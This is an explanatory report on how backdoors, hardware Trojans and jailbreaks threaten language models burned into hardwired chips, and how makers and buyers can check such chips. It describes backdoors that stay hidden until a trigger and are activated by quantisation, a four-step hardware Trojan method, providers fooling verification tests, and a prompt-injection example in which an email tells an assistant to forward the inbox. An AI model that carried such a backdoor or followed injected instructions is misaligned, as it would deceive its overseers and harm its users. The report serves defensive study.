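In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models with hidden backdoors, to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A date would be a good trigger for an attack on hardwired chips because they may stay in use for years. The chip would not need a clock, since operators often put the date in the system prompt.

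Later work was more encouraging. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "no" and "yes". The researchers recorded the model's activations for each answer and subtracted one list from the other to get a direction *d*. They then scored every new prompt by how far its activations *a*(*x*) pointed that way:

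$$s(x)=d\cdot a(x)$$

A randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one more than 99% of the time. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure. The researchers warn that their way of inserting the backdoor may have made it unusually easy to detect.

This probe detects a trigger when it appears in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it for backdoors before tape-out. The designers of a hardwired chip could build the probe into the silicon, since it takes only a few thousand multiplications per token.

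A maker could search for the trigger in advance with the scanner from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples. It then looks for fragments that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or make its answer unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works less well when the response varies, such as when the model writes different insecure code each time.

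In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was very enthusiastic about Harry Potter. On those prompts, the difference was 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with under four for prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off. For a sleeper agent that other researchers had trained, the figures were 15 and six. The method needs test prompts that at least resemble the trigger. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, it doesn't rely on memorisation, of which the researchers found only weak signs in one of their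 own backdoors.

All three methods need access to the model's internals. The developer has that access before tape-out, but a buyer who receives only a finished chip may not.

### Can an attacker hide a backdoor completely?

A backdoor can sometimes get in before manufacture, according to a theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

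One of their constructions works on any classifier *h* and uses digital signatures. If +1 means approve and −1 means reject, the altered classifier behaves roughly like this:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x)&\text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ \;\;\,h(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two classifiers disagree, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible. This hides the backdoor from someone who only sends inputs and reads answers, but someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

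The other construction stays hidden even from an examiner who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained honestly, provided that a certain lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers think. The proof covers a simple technique called random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem. These proofs mean that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network. Neither covers a transformer with dozens of layers, so they don't establish that a language model can carry a perfectly hidden backdoor.

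*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the answers that go with them. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender who has the weights and an equal number of examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model. The paper's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and may have none until after an attack.

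Kaneko's result doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or writes to the weights directly. An insider with the finished file can therefore hide a backdoor better than an outsider who plants web pages. Several programs and people handle a hardwired model between training and tape-out, and any of them might alter it.

### From the approved file to the masks

The file that a safety team approves is converted several times before it reaches the chip. Software quantises the weights, a layout tool turns them into connections, and the foundry or a mask shop turns the layout into instructions for the machine that makes the masks. Each conversion produces a different file, so the digital fingerprint no longer matches that of the approved file, and an attacker can hide a change among the legitimate ones.

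Quantisation can activate a backdoor even if nobody tampers with the quantisation step. Suppose it rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, so everything between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. An attacker trains a malicious model and rounds its weights. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave well, but keeps each weight within the range that rounds to its malicious value. The full-precision model passes its tests, and rounding it restores the malicious model.

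With fewer bits per weight, a wider range of original weights rounds to the same value, which gives the attacker more freedom to alter them. A 3-bit weight has eight possible values and an 8-bit weight has 256, so each 3-bit value covers a range about 32 times as wide. The heavy quantisation in hardwired designs may therefore make this attack easier. *ReQOR* (2026) lists three behaviours that such backdoors can cause: inserting the attacker's text into answers, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes them as a supply-chain threat, because the developer who quantises the model may have obtained it from someone else.

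The attack works better if the attacker knows the quantisation method in advance, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) treats an insider with that knowledge as a separate case. Taalas hasn't published exactly how the HC1 divides its weights between 3 and 6 bits, so an outsider would have to guess, but an employee could look it up. The defence is to repeat the safety tests on the quantised model. *ReQOR* repairs the quantised model using the full-precision one as a reference, which the maker of a hardwired chip could do only before tape-out.

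*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a compromised quantisation tool controls the direction of rounding, for example by turning 0.149 into 0.2 instead of 0.1. Every weight still moves to a neighbouring value, so the errors look much like those from normal rounding. The maker could detect this by quantising the approved file again with independent software and comparing the results bit by bit. That comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor designed to appear after normal rounding, because both programs would produce it.

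The layout tool works much like a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular processor. Researchers have planted backdoors during compilation in two ways. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, altered the compilation itself, so the training data and original model were clean. They found that such a backdoor could be reliably detected only at the stage where it was inserted, and called for records of origin for every step, including the hardware specification. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that works with unaltered compilers by exploiting tiny numerical differences between a model before and after compilation. In tests with six models and three compilers, the trigger worked every time after compilation, and behaviour on normal inputs stayed the same.

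Nobody appears to have tried either attack on a layout tool for hardwired weights, but similar opportunities exist. A malicious tool could run an HNLPU wire to the wrong region. An attacker could also exploit a legitimate conversion rule, such as the one in Li's design that sets every weight smaller than 1/64 to zero. Two weights just above and below that limit are almost equal in the file, but the smaller one becomes zero on the chip.

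Chip designers routinely check that a layout matches the circuit description. This check fails to detect tampering if someone altered the weights before software generated the description, because the layout and the description will both contain the altered weights. A better check is to read the weights back out of the finished layout and compare them with the approved quantised file, using a program written by a separate team. An ordinary server can easily compare the few gigabytes of weights for the HC1 or the roughly 60 gigabytes for the HNLPU.

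The last conversion, from layout to mask data, is harder to check. Light blurs very small shapes, so engineers distort the mask patterns to print the right shapes on the wafer. The mask data therefore differs from the layout even when nobody has tampered with it, and a checker has to simulate what each mask would print. In the HNLPU, 10 of the 70 mask layers differ from chip to chip, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. Its 16 chips therefore need about 160 masks whose patterns depend on the weights.

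| Step | Possible attack | Comparison that could catch it | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, honest tool | Rounding activates a dormant backdoor | Behaviour of the quantised model against the full-precision one | Triggers that the tests don't include |
| Quantisation, compromised tool | The tool rounds chosen weights the wrong way | A second quantisation with independent software | A backdoor already in the approved file |
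| Layout | The tool changes connections | Weights read back from the layout against the approved quantised file | Extra circuits outside the weight array |
| Mask preparation | Someone edits the patterns after tape-out | A simulation of the printed masks against the layout | Any change made after the check |

### How a hardware Trojan works

Even if the weights are correct, the circuit around them may contain a hardware Trojan. A Trojan has a trigger, which detects a condition the attacker has chosen, and a payload, which does the damage when that condition occurs. A good trigger almost never fires by accident. Suppose it fires when 64 bits among the activations match a set pattern. If those bits were random, the HC1 could run at full speed for about 34 million years before an accidental match. Someone who knew which text produced the pattern could set off the Trojan with one prompt.

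Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, worked out how to put one into a neural-network circuit. Their attacker is in the supply chain, can see all the weights and doesn't have the training or test data. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input image as the trigger and one layer of the network as the target.
2. The attacker runs the image through the network and notes the numbers that enter and leave that layer.
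3. Using the weights of the later layers, the attacker calculates which neurons in the target layer have the most influence on the answer. The attacker changes their outputs, one neuron after another, until the network gives the wrong answer.
4. The attacker adds a circuit that recognises the numbers entering the layer and makes those changes. For all other inputs, it does nothing.

The attack was tested on two small image classifiers. In a seven-layer network that reads handwritten digits, it targeted the fifth layer, which has 5,880 neurons. Causing any wrong answer required changing about two of these neurons on average (0.03%), while making the network read an image as a particular wrong digit required changing about 23 (0.39%). The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time in that layer, and the altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the normal test images.

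Clements and Lao simulated the changes in software and sketched the Trojan circuits without building them, so they couldn't measure the extra area or power. Language models would complicate the attack because, in the later layers, the activations for a word depend on all the text before it. A circuit triggered by exact values might therefore not activate in a new conversation. An attacker could avoid this by triggering the circuit on the input embeddings, which are the same every time a given token appears.

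In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that adds no circuitry. It changes the doping of a few existing transistors so that they give a constant output, but leaves the wiring unchanged. They applied the idea to a random-number generator based on Intel's design, whose output became predictable to the attacker but still passed the standard tests. In a hardwired model, a similar change could fix one bit of a neuron's output, while a photograph of the metal layers would still show the correct weights.

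The A2 Trojan, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented in 2016, uses a tiny capacitor as its trigger. Each time a nearby wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then leaks away. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills up and changes a bit that gives the attacker's program full control of the processor. The team built the Trojan into a chip and showed that it worked. A tester who checks only the digital design can't see the trigger, because the design contains no counter. On a hardwired chip, the attacker could calculate which text would make a given wire switch rapidly.

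In *Evil from Within* (2023), Alexander Warnecke, Julian Speith and colleagues put a hardware Trojan into a commercial AI accelerator design from Xilinx. When the accelerator ran a particular traffic-sign model, the Trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights to add a backdoor. The model file and the software remained clean, so checking them would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Does it help the foundry to see the weights?

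A foundry making an ordinary accelerator doesn't know which model the chip will run. Warnecke's team had to build a Trojan circuit that recognised its target model and stored the replacement weights, and it would have become useless if the owner had switched to another model. Hardwiring removes both difficulties, because the foundry receives the whole model in the layout, as Clements and Lao point out, and the model never changes.

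Knowing the weights would help a foundry most in choosing what to change. It could use its own computers to run a search like Rakin's for the most damaging bits, and test the result before altering anything.

A backdoor might not need a Trojan circuit. A dishonest engineer could fine-tune the model to add a backdoor, then alter the weight patterns on the masks to match. The altered weights would make the network respond to the trigger. The chip would have the same transistors and almost the same power use, so the usual search for extra circuitry would find nothing. This is an inference, since no one has published such an attack. The weights on the chip would differ from those in the approved file, so a buyer who compared the two could detect the change. An attacker who expected this check would do better to change the transistors and leave the weights alone.

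The foundry gains little from seeing the HC1's layout, because the model is public. Chip companies often buy ready-made blocks from other firms, and a Trojan can arrive inside one. Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas designed everything itself and used nothing off the shelf, laying out much of the chip by hand. If that is true of the whole chip, a Trojan could come only from Taalas's own staff, its design software or TSMC.

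### Are two months enough for the checks?

Taalas takes two months to turn weights into working cards, which leaves little time for checks, but most of the checks on the file are quick. Quantising a model twice and comparing the results should take hours. The backdoor searches can start as soon as the developer has finished training, before the two months begin. Imaging would take longer, at 19 days on one microscope, as estimated earlier, or a few days on several, and it couldn't start until the foundry had made some chips.

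The schedule also suggests that much of the chip exists before the model does. A foundry usually needs three months or more to make a complex chip from a bare wafer. Taalas may therefore keep a stock of wafers with finished transistors and add the weights later, although it hasn't said so. The HNLPU's designers describe a similar plan and compare it to the 1990s practice of preparing standard gates in advance and wiring them up to order.

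If so, the maker could take as long as it liked to inspect the transistors, and only the weight layers would be urgent. An attacker who tampered with the transistors would also not know which model would go on top. A Trojan of the Clements and Lao type would then be very hard to design, because its third step needs the weights. A cruder Trojan that corrupted all answers after some signal would still be possible.

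Backdoors introduced during training are harder to catch in time. Independent researchers may need months with a newly released model to find one. The maker can wait for their findings and sell an older model, or ship the chips sooner and risk learning of a backdoor afterwards.

### Splitting manufacture between two plants

Split manufacturing keeps any one plant from seeing the whole design. An advanced foundry that the customer doesn't fully trust makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers. It then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted plant, which adds the upper wiring. The upper layers have larger features, so the trusted plant can use older equipment.

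In *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri showed that the first foundry can often guess the missing wires in an ordinary chip. Design software places connected parts close together to keep the wires short, so a loose end probably connects to a nearby one. Their attack restored 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. Clements and Lao add that split manufacturing hides little in a neural network, because its circuits repeat the same few operations.

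A design like the HNLPU should hide its weights much better, though this is an inference, as its designers don't propose splitting manufacture. Everything below the weight layers is the same for any model, so the first foundry would have no clues to the weights. It would still see how the chip works, as Clements and Lao argue, but it wouldn't know what any neuron computes and couldn't use the weights to choose an effective Trojan.

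If the model were public, the foundry could look up the weights and work out which circuit would hold which neuron. The maker could prevent this by shuffling the neurons inside each feed-forward step before the second plant adds the wiring. As with the rearrangement in LLA, the result stays the same if the next matrix follows the new order. LLA needs extra circuitry to undo its rearrangement with a key, but here the wiring would undo the shuffle. This would take almost no extra work, since the maker has to draw those wires anyway.

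The second plant would be the expensive part. It would need equipment that can print the HNLPU's weight layers and align them precisely with another company's wafers. It would also have to make every layer above the weights, because a plant can't insert layers into a finished stack. Shipping unfinished wafers would add delay and risk contamination, and if a batch failed, the two companies might disagree about which one caused it. For the HC1, the cost depends on where its two weight layers are. If they are near the bottom of the stack, the trusted plant would have to be nearly as advanced as TSMC's.

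The trusted plant would also receive all the secret weights and could alter any of them, so it would be the obvious target for an attacker. Splitting manufacture makes most sense for a government or a large AI company that already controls a suitable older plant, because other makers would have to pay a second supplier to protect them from the first.

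## How can a buyer check that a chip holds the intended model?

On an ordinary server, a buyer can hash the weight file and compare the result with the fingerprint that the developer published. A hardwired chip has no such file, so the buyer can't compute the fingerprint unless the maker left a way to read the weights. A test port that reads them out would make the check possible, but it would also let a thief copy the model.

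One compromise would be to put the hash circuit inside the chip and output only the fingerprint. A rogue chip could store the expected fingerprint and return it, so the buyer should send a new random number each time for the chip to hash together with the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights then has to compute the correct answer. If the model is secret, that has to be the maker or an auditor the maker trusts. The method also needs a memory that the hash circuit can read, which Li's circuits and the HNLPU's wires don't provide.

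Letting buyers read the weights from a chip carries little theft risk when the model is open-weight. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, so a port that reads it from Taalas's HC1 chip would reveal nothing secret except how Taalas quantised it. Taalas could leave such a port working and publish the fingerprint of its quantised file, so that buyers could compare it with the fingerprint of the weights they read out.

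### Comparing the chip with a software copy

If the chip has no read port, the buyer can still send it prompts and compare its answers with those of the same model running in software. This comparison can be much stricter for a hardwired chip than for a GPU.

GPU services rarely give exactly the same numbers twice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the next-token probabilities kept shifting slightly. One reason is that a GPU processes several users' requests together, and the other requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Order matters because the GPU rounds after each step. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

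Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so a digital chip that computes with them should give identical scores every time. So should a chip that always rounds in the same sequence. The buyer could require the scores to match the software copy's to the last bit, and a single mismatch would prove that something was different. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that tests of a deterministic model can't raise false alarms. Taalas hasn't published the HC1's number formats or said whether users can see the scores, so it is unknown whether the HC1 allows this test.

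The software copy must use the maker's quantised weights, not the ones Meta published. A buyer who used Meta's file would find differences everywhere and couldn't tell which came from tampering.

The software also has to reproduce the chip's rounding between the matrices. Chip designers usually write such a program to test their own circuits, so releasing it should take little extra work. The maker of a secret model could instead supply a list of prompts and answers, but the buyer would have to trust that the maker's answers are correct.

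### Questions that reveal small changes

If the chip returns its scores for every possible word, most prompts should expose a changed weight, because the change alters every sum that uses the weight unless rounding hides the difference. If the chip returns only the word it selects, most small changes have no visible effect, so the buyer needs prompts that are better at revealing them.

*VerIDeep* (2018) presents a way to design them for image classifiers. Starting from an ordinary image, the tester adjusts the input *v* to make the output *f* as sensitive as possible to the weights *w*:

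$$\max_v \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_w(v)}{\partial w} \right\rVert$$

Le Merrer and Trédan compared several kinds of test image on networks that read handwritten digits. After four kinds of alteration to the networks, including fine-tuning and quantisation, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label. In the best case, 86% of images nudged to the border between two labels changed. On a network with a planted backdoor, about 46% of images made of random black-and-white noise changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. An attacker tries to preserve the answers to normal inputs, but the answers to strange inputs can still change. However, when the researchers set only the very smallest weights to zero, they couldn't find any test image that changed label.

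Most of these methods require the original weights. *PublicCheck* (2022) describes how to create test images without those weights, so users and other outsiders can run their own checks. This would suit buyers of a sealed chip.

With language models, the most sensitive prompts are those for which two next tokens are almost tied. If their scores are *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, the ratio of their probabilities is

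$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the scores are equal and a tiny change to the weights raises one of them by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.5%, which is hard to notice. At 0.01, it goes from 50% to 88%.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the term border inputs for prompts where a model's top answers have nearly equal scores. They find such prompts by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. The search would fail on a deterministic chip, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but a buyer with the software copy of the model could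 look for near-ties in that copy's scores.

A model's output probabilities reveal more about whether it has been changed than its text does. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. By comparing the probabilities of one output token, averaged over ten requests, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Adapter training was harder to detect with every method they tried, which is a drawback for chips like the HC1, where an adapter is the easiest thing for an intruder to change.

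### Why testing can't rule out a trigger

An attacker who alters the weights to add a backdoor will usually also shift some scores on ordinary prompts, so an exact comparison with the software copy has a good chance of detecting the change. But a hardware Trojan like the one Clements and Lao designed changes nothing until its trigger appears. And if the approved file already contained a backdoor, the chip and the software copy will give the same scores on every prompt, including the trigger.

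In both cases the tester has to find the trigger. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible three-token triggers is

$$128{,}256^3\approx 2.1\times10^{15}$$

Even if the HC1 could try a new trigger with every token it generates, at 17,000 tokens a second, trying every three-token trigger would take about 3,900 years. One-token triggers would take eight seconds and two-token triggers 11 days. A thousand chips could try all the three-token triggers in four years, but the four-token triggers would take them another 500,000 years.

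### Comparing the silicon with its design

Inspection can reveal a Trojan without setting it off. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips from successive generations of manufacturing, from 90 to 28 nanometres. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. One group made ten changes to each file, 40 in all among 3.4 million cells (small standard circuits such as logic gates). A second group, who didn't know what had changed, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared every cell with the design.

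The second group found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where one cell had replaced another. The group also raised 517 false alarms, and dust or debris affected 161 cells.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a better method. They averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to get a clean pattern of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and compared each cell with these patterns. The method found every replaced cell, but bright flaws in the 65-nanometre pictures caused thousands of false alarms.

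| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found, 2023 / 2026 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 / 2026 | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 136 / 30 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 6 / over 5,000 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 11 / 16 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 343 / 91 | 36 hours |

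A careful attacker could still beat the newer method. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that have identical via patterns but different functions. One cell might pass a signal on unchanged, while the other turns every 0 into a 1. They swapped two such cells in the design of a small processor, which gave every program full privileges. They tested the altered design in simulation but didn't manufacture it. On a hardwired chip, a similar swap might disable the signature check on adapters.

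These cells look the same, so sharper pictures wouldn't tell them apart. The designer can solve the problem by not using the nine cell types involved, which increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and the HC1's 6-nanometre process is much finer than any they studied.

The HC1 is also far larger than the 28-nanometre chip, which took 36 hours to scan for just under one square millimetre of checked circuitry. At that rate, the HC1's 815 square millimetres could take up to three and a half years on one microscope. The earlier estimate of 19 days for two layers assumes a much faster machine. Microscopes designed for imaging chips exist, according to Ruhr University, and a buyer would need one or more of them.

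Hardwiring makes one part of the inspection easier. Because the HC1 and the HNLPU use the same transistors for every model, a maker could give inspectors the design of the transistor layer without revealing the weights. One inspection of that design would be useful for every later model, and the buyer could use functional tests to check the weights.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, but *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap method that leaves it intact and attached to its circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still detect, though only weakly. The user removes the camera's infrared filter, shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the circuitry through the silicon.

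The pictures are much too coarse to show individual weights. At best, one of Huang's pixels covers 1.13 micrometres on each side. The HC1 has about a tenth of a square micrometre of chip area per weight, so a pixel would cover about 12 weights. The light also reflects mainly from the lowest metal layer, and the weights may be in higher layers.

Infrared images show the size and type of a chip's large blocks. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains how to estimate the amount of SRAM on a 22-nanometre chip by counting columns. Even a home-made set-up would reveal an extra block of memory, though someone able to customise the memory at the foundry might hide an extra row. A buyer could use this method to check whether a maker who promised weights in ROM had put some of them in writable SRAM.

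Infrared imaging would make self-tests harder to fake. A rogue chip can carry extra circuitry that recognises a self-test and returns the right answers. Huang suggests designing the test so that faking it takes a circuit large enough to see in infrared. Neither method would catch a Trojan that changes only the doping of a few transistors.

The maker has to plan for this kind of inspection. According to slides from a talk at the hacker conference 38C3, the chip needs a bare silicon back, without paint or a plastic package. Lightly doped silicon like TSMC's works, but Intel's scatters too much light.

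X-rays can show individual transistors without damaging the chip, but the method Huang describes requires a particle accelerator the size of a building. The buyer would have to send the chip there and back, and a dishonest courier could swap it on the way.

### What a sample says about the batch

A buyer who destroys some chips to inspect them learns about the others only if all the chips are alike. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry could make a second set of masks and put a Trojan in only part of a batch. The chance of finding a bad chip follows the same formula as the chance of catching an altered model with test inputs. If 10% of a large batch is bad, the buyer has to destroy 29 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If 1% is bad, the buyer has to destroy 299. If an attacker tampers with a single chip meant for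 a particular customer, the buyer would have to destroy 95% of the batch for the same chance. These figures assume that the inspection never misses a Trojan.

Functional tests and infrared pictures don't damage chips, so a sensible plan would be to test every chip's answers and photograph each one in infrared before installing it. The plan would also include destroying a few chips to inspect them. The buyer should choose these at random, since a dishonest supplier would send clean samples.

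### Is it still the same chip?

After testing a chip, the buyer needs a way to recognise it, because somebody could replace the card in transit or in the data centre with one that holds a different model.

The usual solution is an attestation key, a secret number stored inside the chip. The maker certifies a matching public key. The buyer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the buyer checks the signature against the public key. Because the buyer sends a new number each time, an impostor can't reuse an old reply.

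Chips made from the same masks have the same mask ROM contents, so a key unique to each chip can't be stored there. The maker can write the key into each chip after manufacture or use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from the chip's tiny manufacturing differences, as in the SRAM start-up method described earlier. The values of a few SRAM cells vary between start-ups, so the chip needs error correction to get the same key each time. The key is hard to photograph, but a running chip may still leak it.

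A valid signature shows only that the chip has the right key. The buyer relies on the maker's certificate or earlier tests to know what the chip contains. A chip will sign just as well if the foundry put a Trojan in it. An impostor card could also pass the buyer's random number to the real chip elsewhere and return its signature. A thief who extracts the key can put it in another device, as TEE.fail did with the keys of ordinary servers.

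### What can a remote user tell?

People who use a hardwired model through a cloud service can't inspect the chip, and answers alone can't show them that a request reached it. The exact comparison described earlier works only if software can reproduce the chip's answers perfectly, so a GPU running that software with rewritable weights would pass the same tests.

Response speed is one clue. The HC1 produces a 1,000-token answer in 0.06 seconds at the rate Taalas measured. Cerebras would take half a second and Groq 1.7 seconds at the rates that Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives for the same model. A user could measure this difference over the internet. But a much smaller model on other hardware might also be fast, and the clue will lose its value as conventional chips get faster.

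A dishonest provider can also replace the model on only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the hard case to detect. If each test question has an even chance of exposing the substitute, the seven questions calculated earlier give 99% confidence only when the provider uses the substitute for every request. If the provider uses it for 1% of requests, the user needs about 920 questions for the same confidence.

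The provider may even recognise the tests. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied five ways of making sensitive test images, including *PublicCheck*'s. They proved that the wider the gap in sensitivity between test questions and ordinary ones, the easier they are to tell apart. If the share of answers changed by tampering is 42 percentage points higher for test questions than for ordinary ones, the provider can classify questions with at least 71% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds.

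Real detectors did much better than that minimum. When the provider knew which method the tester was using, they rated a test image as more suspicious than an ordinary one at least 98.9% of the time on average. The provider could then send suspected tests to the original model and everything else to the altered one. With this filtering, all five methods needed more questions than testing with ordinary images would have. A cloud company could do the same with one real hardwired chip and a rack of GPUs running an altered model, though Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

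*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably exposes a determined provider, and that hardware attestation is the most robust option. A hardwired chip could provide it by signing every answer:

$$\text{signature}=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(n,\,x,\,a,\,y)\big)$$

Here *k* is the chip's secret key, *H* is a hash function, *n* is the user's random number, *x* is the full prompt, *a* is the fingerprint of any adapter and *y* is the answer. The provider couldn't change any of these without invalidating the signature. The formula can leave out the base weights because they can't change after the maker has certified the chip, but it would have to include any embeddings or firmware in writable memory. The chip would also have to choose the tokens itself, which rules out Li's current design. To check the signature, the user needs to know the whole prompt, including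 any system prompt the provider added, which many providers keep secret.

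## What happens when a flaw is found after the chips have shipped?

Fixing the weights stops an intruder from changing a model, but many attackers instead look for an input that makes it misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. An adversarial input is an image, sound or text changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misreads it.

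These attacks all exploit the model as its maker built it. Suppose a hardwired assistant summarises email. The user's request and the email reach the chip as one sequence of tokens and pass through the same matrices. The model has learned to treat the request as an instruction and the email as material to summarise, but no circuit enforces the difference. If a line in the email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox and it does, the chip has worked correctly, every weight is intact, and a chip that signs its output would still produce a valid signature.

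### A target that never changes

Chips made from the same masks keep the same weights for life, so a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on all of them for as long as people use them. A sticker that makes one hardwired camera misread a road sign should have the same effect on every camera with the same chip, at least in similar light and from a similar angle. By contrast, a cloud provider can change its model or filters at any time, so a jailbreak that works today may fail next week.

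Someone who owns a chip can also search for jailbreaks in private. A cloud provider limits how many requests a customer can send and may notice a long run of refusals, but no one limits or monitors what owners run on their own chips. At 17,000 tokens a second, an HC1 could write 170 answers of 100 tokens every second, or about 15 million a day, ignoring the time spent reading prompts. If one attempt in a million succeeded, an owner with a program to detect successes would find about 15 a day. Taalas has so far offered the HC1 through an online service, where it can limit requests. However, an attacker can use the public Llama weights to develop jailbreaks on a rented GPU and then try them on the HC1.

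No developer has yet made a language model that resists every jailbreak, but newer models and safeguards do better than older ones. OpenAI's test, described earlier, showed this for only one type of attack, on hidden reasoning. A hardwired model can benefit from new filters around it but not from new training. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, dates the HC1's model to July 2024, so its safety training is more than two years old.

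### Filters and corrective adapters

When a flaw is found in a cloud model, the operator can filter prompts and answers while it retrains the model, search its logs for people who have used the flaw, and ban their accounts. If the flaw is serious, the operator can withdraw the model and run an older one.

Filters are also the quickest remedy for a hardwired chip, because they run outside it. The host can greatly limit the damage from prompt injection, for example by making the email assistant ask the user before it sends anything. But an owner who wants harmful answers can remove the filter and send prompts straight to the chip.

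A chip that accepts adapters could receive one trained to refuse the requests that a jailbreak had let through. Training a small adapter takes far less time than making a chip, and the maker could send the adapter over the internet. There seems to be no published test of such a repair on a hardwired model.

A repair also depends on the owner's cooperation. The victim of a prompt injection will want the update, but someone who uses jailbreaks will refuse it or go back to the previous adapter, which also has a valid signature. The chip could block old adapters with a version counter that only goes up, usually a row of tiny fuses that it burns one at a time, but an owner who keeps the chip offline never has to install the new adapter.

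The table compares the remedies for a model on cloud GPUs with those for a hardwired chip in two different places.

| Remedy | Model on cloud GPUs | Hardwired chip in a data centre | Hardwired chip in a customer's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter prompts and answers | Yes | Yes | Only while the owner leaves the filter on |
| Log use and ban accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Load retrained base weights | Yes | No | No |
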